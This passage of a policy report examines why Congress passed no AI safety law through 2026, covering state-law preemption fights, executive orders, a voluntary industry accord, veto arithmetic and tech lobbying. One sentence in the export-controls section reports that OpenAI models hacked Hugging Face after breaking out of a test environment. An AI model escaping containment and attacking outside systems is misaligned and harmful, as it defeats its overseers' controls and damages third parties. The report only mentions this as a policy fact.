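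The two sides could make a trade, but they disagree about what kind of preemption it should include. Suppose a federal law gives companies 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, and a state gives them 24. A federal ceiling would override the state's deadline, while a floor would leave it in force, so developers would still have to follow the strictest state. A floor can also be hard to apply. If a state requires reports within 24 hours but only for thefts by foreign governments, its law is stricter than the federal one in one respect and looser in another, and a court might have to decide which is more protective. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* compares the dispute to the one over privacy, on which Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a comprehensive law while states have passed their own.

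### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without creating federal safety rules to replace them. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that cloture requires. Under the Byrd Rule, reconciliation bills can't include provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, so the ban on enforcing state AI laws was an obvious target for a challenge.

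Cruz got around this by making the ban a condition of receiving federal money. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which extends internet service to places that lack it. The Senate parliamentarian concluded that this version complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

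The link to broadband also gave opponents a new argument. According to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025), Cruz's text provided $500 million in new money, but Democrats and advocacy groups said its wording put the program's entire $42 billion at risk. If the money were divided equally among 50 states, a state could turn down its $10 million share of the new money to keep its AI laws, but few governors could refuse an $840 million share of the full $42 billion.

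Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the plan. In Cruz's own state, Republican state senator Angela Paxton called it "federal overreach", according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who wrote the Texas AI law, complained to Cruz's staff and to Texas's other senator, as Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reports. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul asked John Thune to remove the provision.

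On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz. The pause would last five years, and states could keep laws that protect children online or people's names, images and voices. But Axios (2025) reported that states would have to prove such laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Tennessee, Blackburn's state, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers from AI imitations of their voices. Under the compromise, a company accused of copying a singer could have argued that screening every song was a disproportionate burden, and Tennessee would have had to prove otherwise. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that the wording might cause so much litigation that it created a different kind of patchwork.

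Blackburn withdrew less than 24 hours later. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*, she said Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She then joined Maria Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

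Early on 1 July, during a 27-hour series of votes on the budget bill, senators approved the amendment 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

The vote count greatly overstates the opposition. If every Democrat supported the amendment, it needed only four Republicans to pass, and Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Collins were enough. Once Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, Cruz's side was almost certain to lose, so its members had nothing to gain by casting an unpopular vote. Nobody knows how many of the 99 would have accepted the five-year version if she had stayed. The budget bill passed 51 to 50 with the vice president's vote, so Republican leaders also had good reason to drop a side issue that divided their members.

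Concern about catastrophic risk had little to do with the outcome. Blackburn spoke about children, musicians and privacy, and Cantwell about robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which later warned Senate leaders of existential risks, talked about jobs and online safety when it told the Texas Tribune why states should keep their powers. California and New York had not yet enacted their frontier-model laws, so defenders of state powers had few such laws to cite.

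### The defense bill, the order and the framework

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republicans were considering adding it to the annual defense bill. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the idea "a poison pill" and promised to block it, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025). The moratorium had needed only a simple majority in the budget bill, but the defense bill needed 60 votes. The final text didn't include preemption.

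Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 with Cruz beside him in the Oval Office. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to BEAD money not used for building broadband networks. Two White House officials were to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

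A president can't preempt state law by himself, so the order's effect depended on the courts, states' need for money and Congress. By May 2026 the task force existed but the Commerce Department's evaluation had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Colorado did replace its 2024 AI law that month, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original law. No court had ruled by then. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Colorado's governor had doubted the original law since he signed it, and that law dealt with discrimination in areas such as hiring, not catastrophic risk.

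The White House's four-page legislative framework, published on 20 March 2026, asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that relied on existing agencies, and opposed state laws that regulate how developers build models. AP lists the framework's requests to Congress as protecting children, preventing surges in electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. None of these is about catastrophic risk. According to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, House Republican leaders and the White House hoped to attach preemption to a package of child-safety bills, which would have been their third attempt to add it to other legislation.

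These exceptions made preemption more popular but did nothing for AI safety. Many of the objections to preemption in 2025 concerned child-safety laws, which both the Cruz–Blackburn compromise and Trump's order tried to protect. As Congress adds such exceptions, preemption becomes more focused on laws about how companies build and test models. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that Thierer proposed at a House hearing in September 2025 that Congress could override only certain kinds of state law, including frontier-model regulation. That would spare most state laws but override the ones safety advocates most want to keep.

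Still, the framework gave Democrats something to negotiate over. A week after its release, Cantwell said she was "committed" to developing a federal standard, according to *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026), a newsletter republished by Rep. Lieu's office. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the first detailed bipartisan compromise, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. States could still regulate how people use AI but would lose the power to regulate how companies develop it. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits. The limits on states and the new duties would both expire after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

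One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, would override fewer state laws, and Trahan's planned rewrite would override only the weaker ones.

### The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks

The most promising Senate negotiations involved Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader Thune. Thune and Klobuchar had written an AI bill together before, and Thune's support would have largely solved the problem of floor time.

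Cruz considered holding a markup of AI bills on 29 July 2026. In June he said it would be for legislation with "a real chance of passing into law" (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). On 20 July he and Blackburn met Trump to discuss a different package, which combined her child-safety and copyright proposals with preemption. Trump didn't give it a final endorsement. Cruz canceled the markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and no committee voted on catastrophic risk that summer.

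Klobuchar said at a hearing on 30 July that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026).

In September LaCasse reported that the senators were acting largely because of the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning probably added urgency, but it can't have started the talks, because Klobuchar had described the planned bill in July. On 10 September Gold reported that sources considered the senators' bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to act before it adjourned and to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection".

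The negotiators hadn't published a text, but Reuters obtained the bill's main terms, which Stan (2026) summarizes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies with the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, though it isn't clear which ones.

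On paper, safety advocates would have gained a lot from this trade. California can fine a developer that fails to publish a safety plan, but it can't block a dangerous model before release. The Senate bill would have let the federal government do that. But the power would have belonged to the commerce secretary, who works for the president. Under a president who opposes regulation, the department might never use it, and state attorneys general would have lost their own enforcement power. A federal minimum that states could exceed would have protected advocates against this, but it would also have given the industry much less reason to support the bill.

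According to Stan, the senators' main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts, and Cantwell raised her own concerns on 9 September. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described the problem as disagreement over how far to go. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that there would be no committee action before the election.

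The three senators later came close to proposing a bill, apparently in October, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Punchbowl News. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* summarizes their account. The summary is undated, but the headlines listed with it are from late October. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems, which would have made the bill stricter. It also reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. Dropping that power would have left the government with less authority, but would fit Anthropic's own October draft, in which a judge would decide whether to halt a release.

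This is weak evidence that Anthropic stopped the bill, because the three senators could have introduced their text over the company's objections. They may have thought that a safety law needed the support of a leading developer, or the objections may have exposed a disagreement among the senators.

Cruz said in November that bipartisan talks about the next Congress were already under way, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, but the talks had not produced a bill by 4 December. AP reports that lawmakers still haven't agreed on whether to override state standards. The push to add AI measures to the year-end defense bill has centered on chip exports.

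The terms of a deal will change in January. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair, so her objections will carry more weight. Democrats also won six more governorships and full control of six more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues. If those states pass AI laws, preemption will become more valuable to the industry, but more state officials will have laws to defend. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warned in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

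### What differed in California, New York and Illinois

While Congress argued about overriding state laws, three large states passed laws on frontier models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, and signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026.

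All three governors acted before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so they had no more proof of the danger than the Senate did. Many of the same companies lobbied them. Uncertainty and industry pressure alone therefore can't be enough to prevent a law.

Party control is the most obvious difference. Democrats held the governor's office and both chambers in all three states, while Republicans controlled Congress. But Democratic control didn't guarantee a law. In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their largest models and be able to shut them down. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. Some state Republicans have supported regulating AI, as the Texas law shows, though it isn't aimed at frontier models.

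An ordinary bill can pass each of these legislatures with a simple majority, whereas a minority of 41% can block one in the US Senate. This difference would matter more if more of the Senate's safety bills had reached the floor, but most stopped in committee, where a simple majority would have been enough. The governors also preferred to negotiate over frontier rules, though Newsom agreed to them only on the second bill, whereas Trump has usually opposed regulation.

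The state laws also require less than many of the federal proposals would. California's law and the final version of New York's rely mainly on published plans and incident reports, and neither creates a licensing system or a ban. Newsom signed the weaker bill a year after vetoing the stronger one, which is good evidence that scope affected the outcome. But even the Cantwell–Young bill of 2024, which proposed voluntary standards and so would have required less than any of these state laws, failed in Congress.

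The developers disagreed about how states should regulate them. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, while OpenAI preferred what it called "reverse federalism", in which states align their laws around a common baseline. Either approach made the choice easier for state legislators than if every developer had opposed every bill.

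Some of the contrast between the states and Congress may also be chance, because there are 50 state legislatures and only one Congress. If each state had a 6% chance of passing a frontier-model law during this period, three states would pass one on average. Congress, with the same chance, would most likely not pass one. The three laws show that a legislature can act under these conditions, but not that most would.

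Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that state AI laws are increasing the pressure on federal lawmakers to step in. But these laws also make it easier for Congress to defend waiting. Ted Lieu, the California congressman who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, said in June that states would have to provide guardrails until Congress could, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

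### Whether preemption displaced safety

There is some evidence that the dispute over preemption hindered safety legislation, and some that it helped. The dispute could have used up the time and goodwill that a safety bill needed. It could also have given companies that wanted to be free of state laws a reason to accept federal rules in return.

| Attempt | What states would lose | Federal safety duties in return | Outcome |
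|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | None | Senate rewrote it |
| Cruz's version, June 2025 | The same, if they wanted the broadband money | None | Replaced by the compromise |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Enforcement for five years, with exceptions | None | Blackburn withdrew; Senate removed the moratorium 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Terms never settled | None announced | Left out of the final bill |
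| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws it considers too burdensome | None among the priorities AP lists | No law |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Rules on AI development for three years | Safety plans and audits | Partly became the FRONTIER Act |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks, 2026 | State AI laws, with the extent undecided or unpublished | Duty of care; power to block models | No bill by 4 December |

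In 2025 the dispute over preempting state AI laws mostly displaced work on AI safety in the Senate. The Commerce chair put his effort into stopping state rules and proposed none for catastrophic risk. This reflected his priorities more than a lack of time, since he could have held a markup on the testing bill in a morning. The fight also made Democrats suspicious of any federal AI bill that affected state law, as Schatz's reaction in November suggests.

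By 2026, supporters of preemption had twice failed to get it without concessions, and the bipartisan proposals that followed offered safety duties in exchange. Preemption gave Republicans who disliked regulation a reason to negotiate over it, but probably didn't cause their worry about catastrophe. Cruz pursued preemption throughout 2025 but voiced alarm about AI only after the Hugging Face attack.

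The Senate was considering AI safety before the moratorium on state laws was proposed. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing in 2023, and the Commerce Committee approved its bills on standards and testing in 2024. The fight over state laws therefore can't explain why those proposals failed. It helps explain why the Republican leaders of the 119th Congress worked on AI legislation for a year without taking up catastrophic risk. It explains less about the standstill of September 2026, because the reported disputes then were over testing and the reach of federal power, and a deal on state laws would have resolved neither.

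## Presidential orders and voluntary agreements in place of a statute

While senators negotiated over testing and federal power, two presidents dealt with frontier models through orders and voluntary agreements. A president who acts first can make a law seem less urgent, because senators can tell voters that someone is already handling the danger. He can also signal that he would veto a bill. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him, and members of his party would have to defy him or drop the subject. There is more evidence for the effect of veto threats than for the effect of acting first.

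### Biden's order and its revocation

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to test their models internally and with outside experts before release. Eight more companies joined that September. Breaking the commitments carried no legal penalty.

Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act later used the same threshold. But the order gave officials no power to stop a release, even if a company reported alarming test results.

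Most of the order instructed federal agencies, which a president can direct because they work for him. He can impose duties on private companies only under powers that the Constitution or Congress gives him. An existing law let Biden demand reports from companies, but he would probably have needed a new one to create the licensing agency that Sam Altman had proposed to senators.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had been in force for 448 days. Revoking it required only his signature. If a statute had imposed the reporting duty, Congress would have had to repeal it, and 41 senators could have blocked the repeal.

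### The order of June 2026

By May 2026 the Trump administration was planning to review frontier models. A draft order published by Politico would have given the government access to them for 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Trump postponed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser. He signed a revised order less than two weeks later, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The new version cut the 90 days to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

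Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review scheme. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

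Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners would normally get the model before the public does, so the government's access could start earlier than the 30 days before public release that some news reports described. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's 30 days could start on 1 September.

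Trump's order binds agencies but does not require developers to take part in its review. It also states that the review section does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. PPC Land considers the order's logic "structurally identical" to that of Biden's, since both presidents wanted the government to know about powerful models early. But Biden's order required developers to report.

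The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several possible gaps in the scheme: major developers might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order required it to form, so a president who acts without Congress may still need it to fund his plans.

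The administration could also compel developers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. The administration separately asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 system to vetted partners. Other developers had good reason to volunteer for review after seeing a competitor lose two products.

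Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law because they are meant to keep technology from foreign users. Restrictions on foreign customers would not have stopped the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, because those models broke out of a test environment.

### The framework that senators couldn't read

On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it didn't publish the document or say when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Gioino.

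The next day, five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, released a letter about the administration's "unpredictable approach". They asked how officials decide that a model threatens national security, which agencies are responsible, what legal authority supports the export orders, and how a company can challenge them. Five weeks later the framework was still secret, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it.

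Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a public list of the hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. That doesn't justify hiding who makes the decisions or whether a company can appeal. The secrecy also made it hard for senators to legislate. They knew less about the terms than the companies under review did, and they could not tell whether the framework was good enough to write into law or so weak that Congress had to replace it.

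### "A STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT"

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced AI, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Trump responded two days later on his social network. He called warnings about AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported.

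Trump claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. CBS News couldn't tell which rules he meant. He may have meant the June directive, because he also said his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

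Republican senators mostly avoided contradicting Trump, but several kept working on safety bills. John Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's lead in AI, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Josh Hawley, offering what he called "my own perspective", said the government had to make sure frontier models would not "blow up the internet and/or the world". John Kennedy went ahead with his shutdown bill two days after Trump's posts. MeriTalk reported that Ted Cruz didn't comment publicly on the posts. He had earlier supported "rules and guardrails" but called efforts to slow AI an "impossible endeavor".

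House Speaker Mike Johnson was more deferential. He said legislatures tend to "cover things up with red tape and hyper regulation" and suggested that Trump summon the AI leaders to a meeting instead.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump held such a meeting two weeks later. He and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, although both companies had made the voluntary commitments of 2023.

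Each signatory agreed to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members would oversee this work. The accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose who examines it, and a clean report from one company may mean much less than a clean report from another.

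Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Trump signed the accord fifteen days after dismissing the danger as a hoax.

The same day, he ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The order applies only to the government, but it could confuse the debate over a ban, because a bill against "superintelligence" could now sound like a ban on all AI. Sponsors therefore have more reason to write their own definition, as Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar did.

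| Action | Legally binding on | Effect of a president changing his mind |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models; federal agencies | Trump revoked it, which ended the reporting duty |
| Trump's review order, June 2026 | Federal agencies | Trump dropped the 90-day draft and signed a 30-day version |
| Export directive, June 2026 | Anthropic | The administration can lift or replace it without Congress |
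| Review framework, August 2026 | No developer, since taking part is voluntary | The administration can rewrite it without Congress |
| Accord, September 2026 | Nobody | Trump or any company can abandon it |

### Whether acting first made a law seem unnecessary

Biden's record is evidence against the idea that presidential action takes the place of legislation. After he signed the order, his administration asked Congress to develop AI policies, according to WFTV, and Democrats controlled the Senate for another 14 months. The order doesn't seem to have made its supporters complacent either, since Maria Cantwell and Todd Young tried in 2024 to write the AI Safety Institute into law.

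The order may also have hurt their bill by giving Republicans a partisan reason to oppose legislation on the subject. Biden acted before Congress did, a year before an election, which associated the subject with him. Cruz attacked the bill as an extension of Biden's order.

The June 2026 order had a mixed reception in Congress. AI companies hoped it would strengthen the case for a federal law, and Altman was lobbying on Capitol Hill the next day, Semafor reported. But the order disrupted talks. Cantwell said that before the order "we were willing to talk", and Republican Mike Rounds asked for a few days "to put everything together again". Ted Lieu said the order wasn't enough. Within two months, Mark Warner had released his AI framework and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act. The order may have delayed some negotiators, but it didn't persuade them that the problem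 was solved.

The accord came too late to have caused that autumn's standstill. The talks between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had already stalled by the day it was signed, and Cruz objected to Warner's bill that same day. The accord might have made it easier for Republicans to avoid the subject during the campaign, but the talks reportedly came close to producing a bill in October.

### What a veto would require

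Before the midterm elections, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). When he repeated the threat on 20 November, he said he expected it to make Democrats moderate their policies and work with him, according to *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). He named healthcare and immigration as possible subjects for a deal.

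Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, so the new Democratic caucus of 56 would need 11 of the 44 Republicans, plus one more for each Democrat who defects. Ending debate takes 60 votes, which would require only four Republicans if the caucus held together. Hawley, Kennedy, Thune and Cruz have each sponsored or negotiated a bill on advanced AI's dangers since 2025, but even if all four joined every Democrat in supporting the same bill, it would be seven votes short of an override. An override would also need a two-thirds majority in the House, or 290 votes if all 435 members voted.

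The veto threat can affect a bill well before it reaches Trump. Republicans who vote for a doomed bill annoy the president without getting a law, so some of the four might drop out. The majority leader then has less reason to spend up to nine days of session on the bill, unless he wants a campaign issue. Democrats can't wait for a new president during the 120th Congress, because it ends slightly before Trump's term does.

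Congress can override a veto when it strongly supports a bill. In January 2021 the Senate voted 81 to 13 to override Trump's veto of the annual defense bill. An AI safety measure attached to such a bill would have a better chance than a standalone bill, because Trump would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop it.

Democrats could also write a bill Trump would sign. Sanders told NPR that Trump "changes his mind every day" and might be persuadable on AI safety (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested aligning Democratic proposals with the White House's March framework, but he told AP that this might leave constituents' concerns unaddressed. The accord may be a better starting point for a safety law. A bill could require outside audits, which six companies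 have already promised and Trump has endorsed. Such a bill would be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act if it left out the power to stop a dangerous model.

The Korea Times cites the 2007–08 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic as times when a Republican president worked with congressional Democrats, but in both cases the president wanted Congress to act. On AI safety, Democrats may first have to persuade Trump that a law is necessary.

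### How much presidents explain

Republican senators still wrote bills despite Trump's opposition. According to Stan, the draft that Thune and Cruz negotiated with Klobuchar would have let the government block certain unsafe models. It came three months after Trump's order had disclaimed any mandatory approval system. A senator can draft such a bill with little political risk, but holding a vote is riskier because it forces other Republicans to choose publicly between the bill and the president.

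Republican leaders sought Trump's approval before moving AI legislation. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn took their own package to him in July, and Johnson promised to coordinate the House's discussions with him, Semafor reported. Trump's opposition is therefore a good partial explanation for the lack of committee votes in 2025 and 2026, although Cruz had his own objections to regulation for much of that time. It can't explain why AI safety received little legislative attention in 2023 and 2024, when President Biden was asking Congress to legislate and his party controlled the Senate.

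## Lobbying and campaign money

Technology companies were already lobbying senators on AI in 2023 and 2024, years in which Trump's opposition can't explain why the Senate passed no AI safety law. Money generally helps a bill's opponents more than its supporters, because opponents need to win over only one of the people who can stop it. It is harder to tell how far money has held back safety legislation. The leading developers spent little on lobbying in 2023, several large companies endorsed an early safety bill, and in the 2026 elections the groups that wanted stricter rules spent at least as much as their opponents.

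### What the companies report

Companies that employ lobbyists must tell Congress every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. Issue One, a group that studies money in politics, adds up the spending in these reports. The table takes Issue One's 2025 totals from Raw Story and Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and its early 2026 totals from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry. The latest figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) and, for Meta, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

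| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million | $5.9 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $4.1 million | Usually above $3 million a quarter |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $2.6 million | At least $2 million |
| Nvidia | Almost $5 million | $1.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | Little over $1 million in its largest quarter | $1.6 million | $2.1 million |
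| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |

Meta spends the most, but its third-quarter spending rose only 16% from 2023 to 2026. It reported $5.1 million for the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023. It spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year and $2.1 million in the same quarter of 2026. OpenAI spent $380,000 in all of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, also registered in 2023 and reported $120,000 for the third quarter. Its founders later spent far more on elections.

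Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Probably little of that work concerned catastrophic risk. The organizations that reported lobbying on AI in 2023 included Coca-Cola, Nike and the major sports leagues.

### What the totals leave out

These totals don't show how much a company spent against safety rules. The reports list subjects without dividing the money among them, and a company that lists a bill may support or oppose it, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Anthropic's report for the third quarter of 2026 covered child safety, chip exports, data centers' electricity costs and Trump's order renaming AI. Nvidia's included 6G networks and quantum computing. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity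 tests for frontier models and on safety oversight, but its filing doesn't show whether it wanted more oversight or less.

Companies also count their lobbying spending differently. Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law, which includes lobbying of state governments but leaves out contacts with many federal officials. OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the federal lobbying law.

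The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' combined spending for the quarter at $7.5 million, but their own filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the different definitions. Double counting is a likelier reason, because a company's total already includes its payments to outside lobbying firms, which also file reports.

The reports also exclude political donations, grants to think tanks and most advertising aimed at voters. In 2025 American Edge, an advocacy group that had received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending at least $1 million on ads supporting the moratorium on state AI laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

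Trade associations make a company's position harder to identify. TechNet, whose members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state frontier-model laws until national standards existed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later opposed the broader ten-year moratorium as "far too blunt an instrument".

### Advocates and congressional fellows

Several nonprofits lobby for safety laws, though they disagree, as senators do, about what those laws should be. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation in March 2024. The group supported the Cantwell–Young bill that year and campaigned against the moratorium in 2025. Tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, so the Center for AI Safety lobbies through a separate Action Fund. ControlAI, which started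 in Britain, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.

Donors have also paid for AI expertise in Congress. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows placed by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some worked for congressional committees, including Senate Commerce. Critics worried that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to speculative disasters. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

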